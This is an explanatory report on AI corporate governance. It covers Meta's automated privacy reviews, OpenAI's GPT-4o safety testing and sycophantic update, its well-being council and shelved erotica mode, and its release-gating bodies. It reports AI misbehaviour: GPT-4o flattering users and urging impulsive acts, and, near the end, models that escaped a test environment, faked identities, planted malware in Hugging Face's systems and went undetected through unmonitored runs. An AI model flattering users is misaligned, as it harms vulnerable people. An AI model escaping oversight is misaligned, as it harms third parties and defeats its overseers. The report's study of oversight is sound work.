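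Documents obtained by Allyn and Bond (2025) for *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* show that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would confirm before launch that it had met these requirements. Human review would no longer be the default, but the product team could choose it if a project involved new risks or the team wanted more feedback. EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites a report in The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority over decisions to delay a launch.

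Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions," still used human expertise for novel and complex issues, and was auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews involving AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content, which are hard to call low-risk. Still, there may be many minor updates in those areas, and reviewers who spend their days approving them have less time for serious changes. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy employee, told Allyn and Bond that automation could reduce duplicated work if people checked it.

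A bigger concern is that product teams themselves decide whether a project is low-risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not primarily judge them on privacy. It does judge product teams on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. A team can answer every question honestly and still miss a problem that a specialist would have recognized.

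Microsoft also uses a questionnaire. For the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features it reviewed in the year to June 2026, employees answered a few factual questions and software directed them to the relevant requirements. Microsoft says that projects meeting the sensitive-use criteria go to human reviewers even if the product team doesn't want them to, while product teams at Meta could generally decide whether to send their projects to human review. Both systems rely on the team to describe its project accurately.

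Meta's plan would apply differently in the European Union, where its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and user data. The EU also has stricter rules for online platforms. This exception fits what Short and Toffel found about surveillance by regulators.

### Refusals and signatures

When Microsoft refused the California agency, it took a position people could hold it to and gave a reason they could test against later decisions. The signatures on Meta's chatbot standards, by contrast, spread responsibility for the rules across so many people that it is hard to say who decided anything.

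This can happen even when everyone who signs is careful. A lawyer may confirm that a rule is legal, a policy specialist that the company can defend it, and an engineer that a model can follow it. Each can reasonably assume that somebody else, perhaps a chief ethicist, is considering whether the rule is right. But a chief ethicist's signature on a document of more than 200 pages doesn't show which rules the ethicist read closely, or whether the ethicist could have struck one out. If the rules later cause a scandal, everyone who signed can blame the others, and the company can call the result an error without saying whose it was.

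A list of approvals also makes a decision look better tested than it may have been. An employee uneasy about a rule will probably hesitate to challenge it after seeing that legal, policy and ethics staff all accepted it. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence. The approvals alone don't prove that Meta's process was theater, since someone may have objected to an early draft and had worse passages removed. But the published parts of the document record only agreement, while messages in the New Mexico case show there was also disagreement about AI companions.

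More documents could settle some of this. The most useful from Microsoft would be a list of the projects its reviewers recommended against and what senior leaders then decided, even with customers' names removed. The most useful from Meta would be the drafts and comments behind its chatbot standards, and the number of launches that human reviewers blocked or delayed before 2025. If that number was close to zero, automation may have removed a process that was already ineffective. If it was in the hundreds, Meta was giving up a working check on launches, and its audits of the automated decisions would need to catch the same problems before users found them.

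## Safety testing of GPT-4o under a launch date

The reviewers at Microsoft and Meta mostly judged plans for products, but companies also test the models themselves. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launching it in May 2024 and tested later updates too. Its staff raised doubts twice, first about how little time they had for the tests and then about the model's behavior, but OpenAI launched both times.

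### One week in spring 2024

Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to rush a new testing protocol called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defined a catastrophe as an incident that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to use the protocol. According to the Washington Post's story in the Sun Journal, testers completed the evaluations in one week although employees complained. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The employees expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI was treating the protocol as an afterthought.

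OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process," though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively and initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he called the timing "squeezed." He had seen the problem coming in April and had talked to company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They agreed that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team then held rehearsals and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could begin as soon as the model was ready.

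The fallback plan makes the launch party look less damning. If OpenAI was going to launch one version or the other, its leaders didn't need the test results before inviting people. But the plan also means the tests were set up to affect which version OpenAI released, and probably not the release date.

The tests had an agreed failing result. The technology site Neowin reported that under the framework OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below. GPT-4o scored medium on persuasion and low in the other three categories, so its persuasion score was the highest that still allowed a release. Someone had to judge whether that score was medium or high, and such judgments take time. The preparedness team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which receives a scorecard of the risks and advises leaders on changes, that the group would have only a limited period to analyze the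 results.

Testing extended beyond the single week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of the model from early March to late June. This gave them about two months before the launch, and some testing continued for more than a month after it. The later testing may have covered the features OpenAI had held back.

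A fixed date can help a review, since the team did the rehearsals and bookings because it knew how little time it would have. The harm depends on the results. If they are all clearly fine, a week may be plenty, but a strange result calls for more tests and a debate about what it means. The published results don't show what OpenAI would have done if GPT-4o had come close to "high" two days before the launch.

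Former employees did not think the rush was unusual. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, said safety work was repeatedly rushed to meet shipping dates. The preparedness team's representative said the team's view afterward was "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in the future.

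### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after the launch. For an update in April 2025, its engineers combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that during training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

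Each change in the update had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the launch decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. They then ran A/B tests, giving these versions to a small number of users and comparing their reactions. Users preferred the answers of a version that staff called HH. Four employees said users were also more likely to come back to it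 every day.

OpenAI also runs what it calls a vibe check, in which people who know the intended behavior well talk to each new model and judge how it feels. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. The team thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated the user too much.

Leaders now had good quantitative results, but testers had a bad impression of the model. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It launched the update because the users who had tried the model seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Neither account mentions any role for the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

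The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests measured those same ratings, along with people's preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery should do well on such a test. By then, the product team also considered how often people returned to ChatGPT an important measure, so users' behavior gave the company a commercial reason to favor HH too.

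The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team used the word internally but left it out of its formal verdict. A vague concern is easier to discount than an explicit warning about sycophancy, which OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged.

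Sycophancy was also a known risk. A researcher had identified it in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked it.

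Withdrawing HH only partly solved the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, called GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in math, science and coding. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

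### Why the doubts did not stop the launch

Neither account of the 2025 update mentions a deadline. The testers gave their opinion before the launch, and leaders heard it. An extra month would probably have made little difference, because the testers would still have had only an impression to weigh against the numbers. In 2024, by contrast, the staff wanted more time. They had tests, a fallback plan and a score that would rule out a release, but a late or confusing result could have left leaders with too little time to respond properly. Ethics staff at technology firms had similarly complained about product teams that consulted them just before deployment.

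In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not agreed on how to measure it or how much should fail a model. In the vibe check, a team could report that a model felt off, but OpenAI had no rule for how serious that concern had to be to delay a launch. OpenAI did have tests for other misbehavior, such as hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

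Leaders still had to decide how much weight to give the testers' doubts. There is a reasonable case for discounting them, since experienced testers can be wrong and some will dislike any change of tone. A company that waited whenever one tester felt uneasy might never update anything. It would help to know how often OpenAI's testers had raised the same doubts about earlier versions that turned out fine, but the post-mortem doesn't include that figure.

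But a delay would have done little harm. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance, so few people would have noticed if it had arrived a few weeks later. It had also A/B tested several other candidates, and one of those might have worked instead. Leaders put the burden of proof on the testers when OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, which is hard to justify even if the testers were often wrong. Still, if OpenAI's account is accurate, its leaders did consider holding HH back, so the vibe check was not theater.

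### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised better training techniques and more guardrails for honesty. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called it "relatively thin" but was delighted with the longer post-mortem, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. In that post-mortem OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
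- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests;
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of known limitations.

The public evidence on whether OpenAI kept these promises is uneven. The work on sycophancy seems to have had results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Good new tests could explain these improvements, but a new model could also have improved for other reasons. The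 alpha phase is hard to assess because OpenAI promised it only "in some cases."

OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most and is the hardest to check from outside. Outsiders would need a case in which the metrics looked good, testers objected, and OpenAI delayed the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing seven months after the update, do not report such a case.

The old pressure had reportedly returned by October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This didn't break any of the promises, but it would again give whoever weighed the next tester's doubts a strong reason to prefer whatever brought users back.

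The dispute over OpenAI's testing has since moved to its unreleased models, which attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* later alleged that the company had failed to follow its own policies and had put rapid development ahead of safety. The allegations concern the security of OpenAI's test environments, not ChatGPT's behavior.

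### What a red team can decide

OpenAI said in 2025 that it used red teams for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products. Its account of the April update mentions expert testers but no red team. A red team would probably have found the model's flattery, since ordinary users noticed it within hours, but it might not have had the authority to stop the launch.

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six public red-teaming exercises, on models that included GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. The exercises differed in almost everything, including what decisions they informed. Some looked for a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others looked for anything harmful. Two exercises ran for six or seven months before release, but crowdworkers in others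 spent 30 to 50 minutes on each task.

Those time limits led some evaluators to keep attacking the model in the same way because it was easy, which could leave more complicated risks untested. A tight launch date could similarly narrow a company's own testing without anyone deciding to skip part of it.

All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Developers made or proposed fixes, often described in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they worked. But the sample can't show how often red teams stop a release, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases by searching for published reports and news stories. A company that quietly dropped a model after a bad test would have little reason to publish a report.

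They also point out that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team may be willing to recommend it but usually lacks the power to enforce it. They suggest mixed teams, with some way of holding companies accountable for disclosing what the teams recommended and how the companies responded.

Outside researchers who reported flaws also found companies slow to respond. In one of the rare exceptions, OpenAI made it harder to extract training data from ChatGPT, but only after the researchers published their attack, which they did 90 days after first telling the company. Axon's board had also gotten more from the company after speaking out publicly.

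Feffer and colleagues consider red teaming valuable, and in every case it exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their argument about security theater is narrower than its reputation: they object to companies and regulators treating red teaming as an answer to every safety concern. They warn that it could become an "approval-stamping process" when nobody explains what the testers found or what the company fixed. They propose questions for planning an exercise, such as what level of risk is acceptable, whether there is a time limit and who must carry out the fixes. The question about acceptable risk would have exposed the gap in OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. None of the questions directly addresses who can stop the release, though, and a company could answer them all and still launch whatever the result.

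Microsoft's red team has responded to some of the skepticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that the team had carried out by October 2024. Its main defense of red teaming is that it can discover new harms, while standard safety benchmarks measure known ones. In one operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to build an automated scammer that could hold a conversation. In others, team members played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, over several rounds of chat.

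Bullwinkel and colleagues also criticized safety research for concentrating on attackers and neglecting ordinary people who set off harmful behavior by accident. OpenAI's testing had the same weakness three months later, when the tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. They argue that people have to judge some outputs themselves, for example by asking whether an answer makes them uncomfortable. OpenAI's Model Behavior team did something similar with HH, so the paper gives some support to the kind of evidence OpenAI's leaders discounted.

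But Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. Testers who won't have to make the repairs have less reason to play down a fault, but they also have no control over what happens next. Only one of the paper's five case studies describes a completed fix, in which developers replaced an outdated component that could have given attackers access to internal resources. None describes a delayed launch. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that securing AI is never finished. If so, somebody other than the red team has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough.

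Other Microsoft researchers are more worried about the testers' position. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024), Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or raise concerns publicly, sometimes because of nondisclosure agreements. Companies also use the work to reassure people, as OpenAI did when it featured red teaming in its announcement of Sora, a video generator. The essay draws on related research rather than a study of red teams, so it can't show how often testers keep quiet.

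Gillespie and colleagues also see a commercial reason to take red teams seriously, because business customers want chatbots that behave reliably. That should help testers who find faults that annoy customers, but it didn't help with HH, because the test users liked its fault.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that companies bring in red teams too late to question the decisions that matter. They say the original purpose of red teaming was to challenge a plan before anyone approved it, not to attack a system already built. They want red teams to start by asking whether a project needs AI at all and what the system must never do. They accept that a company need not address every risk a red team finds, but they consider the exercise "performative" unless the company tracks the findings, decides which matter most and checks that the fixes work.

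A red team working this way on the April update could have asked, before any training, what a chatbot would learn from users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI could then have dropped that signal and given up only an experiment. By the time the Model Behavior team tried HH, acting on the team's doubts meant giving up a finished update that users seemed to like.

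## OpenAI's well-being council and the plan for erotic chat

OpenAI's testers mostly judge models the company has already built. In October 2025, OpenAI also announced a council of outside experts who could question a product while engineers were still working on it. Three months later, the council unanimously opposed a planned mode of ChatGPT that would write erotica for adults. OpenAI continued with the plan, then shelved it in March 2026, by which time it had several other reasons to stop.

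### Two announcements on one day

OpenAI had been consulting some of the experts informally since early 2025. That September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said that the council would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but that the company "remains accountable for the choices we make." OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) named the members on October 14 and promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It also repeated that OpenAI was accountable: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

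A company that writes this accepts blame if a product does harm, but keeps the right to ignore its advisers. Neither post gives the council the right to see a product before launch or to publish its advice. Axon's ethics board at least had operating principles that required the company to consult it.

Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, reported that the council had eight members, none of whom specialized in suicide prevention. They had met once, the week before, mainly to get to know the teams they would advise. A lawsuit had already accused ChatGPT of acting as a teenager's "suicide coach," and in September dozens of suicide prevention experts had urged OpenAI to consult people with expertise like theirs.

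The members did not all distrust chatbots. Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, had said that a bond with a machine could be better than no connection at all. Sara Johansen, who founded a digital mental health clinic at Stanford, saw "great potential" in AI for mental health support. Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behavior and technology, had published data against the claim that internet access harms mental health. But the psychologist Tracy Dennis-Tiwary had called the use of such unreliable technology among children and other vulnerable people an "immense ethical concern." OpenAI would probably have chosen different members if it had wanted a panel that would oppose any intimate use of chatbots, so a unanimous objection from this group is more informative than one from known critics.

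Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults starting in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he had not warned his employees and that some were frustrated, partly because of the timing. If Altman's own staff did not know in advance, the council probably didn't either, though someone may have mentioned the plan at its first session.

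Critics of the plan included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to the way society treats R-rated films. He also said the company would still respond to users in a mental health crisis. This is a serious argument, and the council cannot fully answer it with its expertise. Psychologists can estimate what erotic chat might do to people, but those estimates don't settle whether adults should be free to take that risk.

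### What the council said in January

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, about three months after Altman had announced it publicly. The members unanimously opposed it, arguing that AI-written erotica could make people emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would inevitably get access to it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns.

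This is good evidence that leaders had decided before the briefing. The decision could still be changed, though, since something did change it within about two months. The reports don't mention OpenAI citing the council to defend the erotica plan, but introducing a panel of psychologists on the same day may have made the plan look more carefully considered than it was.

The council raised two problems that need different remedies. Better age checks could keep more minors out, but even perfect ones would not stop a lonely adult from becoming attached to the chatbot. To address dependence, OpenAI would have had to study it or change the product.

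OpenAI's age check estimated whether users were over 18 from how they used ChatGPT, and at one point it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would let through about 12 million, though not all of them would have looked for erotica. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that OpenAI told the Journal its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. That reply leaves open whether an industry-standard error rate is low enough for erotic chat.

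OpenAI did plan to limit adult mode to text at first, with no erotic images, audio or video. The press accounts do not say when the company decided this, so the limit could have been a concession to the council or part of the plan from the beginning.

### Objections from employees

Employees had raised some of the same dangers. They worried that people would use the feature compulsively, ask for increasingly extreme material and let it crowd out their real relationships. Engineers also had trouble making the feature work. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. When they added such content to the training data, the models also described illegal acts such as bestiality and incest, which were hard to filter out.

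Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president over the team that writes the rules for using OpenAI's products, told colleagues she opposed the plan. OpenAI fired her after a leave of absence in early January. According to Futurism, which drew on the Journal's reporting, OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee and denied that the concerns she had raised at work were related to her departure. Beiermeister called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false."

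The public facts don't settle why she lost her job. She had opposed the plan and was fired soon afterward, which is a reason to ask whether one caused the other but not evidence that it did, and a company can't keep every employee who has objected to something. Still, colleagues who knew only that she had objected and was then fired may have become more cautious. The council's members ran less risk because they had careers elsewhere.

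Another senior employee left over the plan and told the Financial Times why: "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." This was close to the council's argument about dependence.

### From delay to indefinite hold

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users." It acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems but said adult mode was still coming. Later that month the Journal published its account of the council's opposition.

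In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. The company wanted long-term research into the effects of sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding on the product, according to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence." It also wanted to concentrate on tools such as coding assistants and drop "side quests," as Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* put it. OpenAI announced the closure of its video app, Sora, in the same week.

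The call for research shifted the burden of proof to OpenAI. In October Altman had said the company could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases," which left others to show that erotic chat was dangerous. By March the company said it needed evidence before it could decide to launch. Neither the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o in 2025 nor Ball achieved such a shift.

OpenAI does not appear to have revived the plan since. In September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's usual restrictions on erotic content still applied (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). But the company has never said it dropped the plan permanently.

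### Which objection stopped it

The case counts as a documented reversal, but that requires only that the objection came before the reversal, not that it caused it, and by March almost everyone with an opinion opposed the plan.

Press accounts differ on which objections mattered most in OpenAI's decision to shelve erotic chat. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* describes investor criticism and resistance inside the company as reportedly decisive. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* lists the council alongside the other critics without ranking them. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors "may have been" decisive, but this is the outlet's own guess. All three rely on the same Financial Times story, so they are not independent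 sources.

The investors' argument was hard to dismiss. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, but some investors replied that the product had a "relatively small upside" and could damage the company's reputation. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Elon Musk's company xAI had recently received very bad publicity after people used its Grok chatbot to make fake sexual images of real people, including children.

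The change of business focus best explains why OpenAI cut adult mode when it did. The council had given its opinion in January, and the faults in the age checks were not new. In late March, however, OpenAI began cutting projects outside its core business, including Sora, and none of the accounts attributes the Sora decision to the council. OpenAI might therefore have cut adult mode even if its advisers had strongly supported it.

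A shortage of time and money explains the call for research less well. OpenAI could have repeated its early March explanation that other work came first, but it instead made any future launch depend on learning more about emotional attachment, the council's main concern. This is the best public sign that the council's argument had some effect, though a weak one. Employees had made similar points, and a company abandoning a product may prefer to talk about research than about nervous investors.

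The evidence suggests that the council could not have stopped the plan alone, since OpenAI kept working on it after the January meeting even though employees were objecting too. But the council may have added enough to the other pressures to change the result. Judging whether it did requires knowing what OpenAI would have done with the council's approval. Executives could then have told worried investors and employees that a panel of independent psychologists supported the plan. The council's opposition prevented them from saying this, which may have mattered even if the members changed nobody's mind at OpenAI.

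Dated records could narrow this down. If OpenAI limited the feature to text or postponed the launch just after the January meeting, and the people responsible gave the council's reasons in their messages, the council would deserve much of the credit. It would deserve less if executives discussed only costs, investors and age checks. It would also help to know whether the investors had heard about the council's vote when they complained. If they had, their objection was partly an effect of the council's, and it would be a mistake to count the two as rival causes. Without such records, any probabilities assigned to these causes would be little better than guesses.

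If OpenAI brings adult mode back as soon as its age checks improve, without having studied attachment, the council's main argument probably had little influence. It would be a better sign if the company published its research on attachment, asked the council what it thinks, and explained any disagreement.

### What the leak added

The council's warning may have had more influence after the Journal reported it than when members gave it in the January meeting. In January they were speaking privately to a company that had already told them its plans. OpenAI could listen and continue, and almost nobody outside would know. After the report, customers, investors and legislators could read that the company's own experts had unanimously opposed the product.

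OpenAI had chosen these experts and advertised their qualifications, so it could hardly call them uninformed. The phrase "sexy suicide coach" also echoed an accusation the company was already facing in court. If OpenAI had launched the feature and a user had come to harm, the family's lawyers could have pointed out that its own advisers had warned it. Ignoring the council had become riskier, even though its opinion hadn't changed. Axon's board members got a similar result, but they had to resign publicly to get it.

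The order of events fits this explanation. Before the report, OpenAI was saying that adult mode was still coming, and within weeks it had no release date. But the plan had already been delayed, and Sora's closure came in the same short period, so the timing can't show how much the leak contributed. It is also unclear who talked to the Journal. The report included age-check figures and employees' worries, so some of its sources may have been staff rather than council members.

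If the leak did matter, so did the council, because without the council there would have been no unanimous vote to report. But relying on leaks is a poor way to run an advisory body. A company that expects its advisers' opinions to reach the press may show them less or choose less outspoken ones. And if advisers have no agreed way to publish their views, the public will learn of them only when someone breaks a confidence.

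OpenAI continued to promote the council. In late February, between the January meeting and the Journal's report, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credited the council with helping on a feature that would let adult users name a trusted contact. In April, after the report, a document from Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European child-safety network, still described the council as guiding OpenAI's work. The council may well have improved such features. Individual members had earlier helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. But OpenAI already wanted to build those features and was asking how, whereas on erotica the council was telling it not to build something its chief executive had promised.

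By June 2026 the company's page listed six members, down from eight. Johansen and Przybylski were missing, with no reason or departure date given. The page still carried its original date of October 14, 2025, and described the six as "this initial group," so a new reader would not have known that anyone had left. The two may have resigned over adult mode or left for unrelated reasons. OpenAI does not seem to have purged skeptics, since both had been among the more optimistic members and Dennis-Tiwary was still listed.

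## OpenAI's power to stop its own releases

The well-being council could advise OpenAI not to build something, but it could not prevent a launch. Other bodies at OpenAI have a formal role in deciding whether to release a model. In 2026 the company delayed one major model and cancelled another, which raises the question of how much those bodies influenced the two decisions.

### The test in India

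Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before either company released them. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported this in the New York Times in June 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told him about it. Microsoft at first denied that it had used any OpenAI model in India. After investigating further, it confirmed that a small number of users had seen results from an early GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo had heard that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it found out.

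According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also writes that Sam Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one of them.

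The joint board had the same weakness as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program, because it could review only what the companies brought to it. The directors also relied on the executives they were meant to supervise to tell them which reviews had taken place.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI wrote the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023 and applied it to GPT-4o the following spring, on a tight launch schedule. Under that version, a Preparedness team did the technical work and reported regularly to a Safety Advisory Group of company staff. The rules that mattered in 2026 come from a revision, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

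The revised framework covers three kinds of capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. In each, a model can reach a High level, where it significantly increases an existing danger, or a Critical level, where it creates an unprecedented kind of danger. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

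Before a launch, staff test the model and send the advisory group a report on its capabilities. If the group concludes that the model has crossed a threshold, it also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI tells the group to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

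The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The framework calls this role OpenAI Leadership. Leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and it appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. If the group is slow, leadership can decide without it, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster.'"

The Safety Advisory Group is therefore only advisory, despite its place in the release process, but it has some protection that Axon's ethics board and the well-being council lacked. OpenAI says it documents the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations. An executive who rejected a recommendation would know that colleagues might find out.

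### The directors' committee

The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors, is the body with real power over the executives. Altman sat on an early version of it but left in 2024, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until managers had dealt with its concerns. Under the 2025 framework the committee can review leadership's decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

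In October 2025, OpenAI made commitments that strengthened the committee's position, and in return the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose its new corporate structure. The committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. The committee could require safeguards or halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter would not sit on the business's board but could attend all its meetings and see the safety information it received. On safety questions, that board was to consider the company's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

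These terms come closer to a veto than anything else in the cases so far. But Kolter said in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

That confidentiality is defensible, since executives may be more candid with directors who won't repeat what they hear. A committee can also get what it wants without a vote, by asking a question that leads a team to do more work. But an outsider cannot tell such a committee from one that has approved everything it reviewed.

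### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI said that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Fortune (2026) reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated. The models faked identities and planted malware, and the breakout went undetected for months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

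A release gate could not have prevented this, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released anything. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have stopped the attack, but it had not applied the same protection to its own testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. This looks like the gap that two employees had warned executives about by email.

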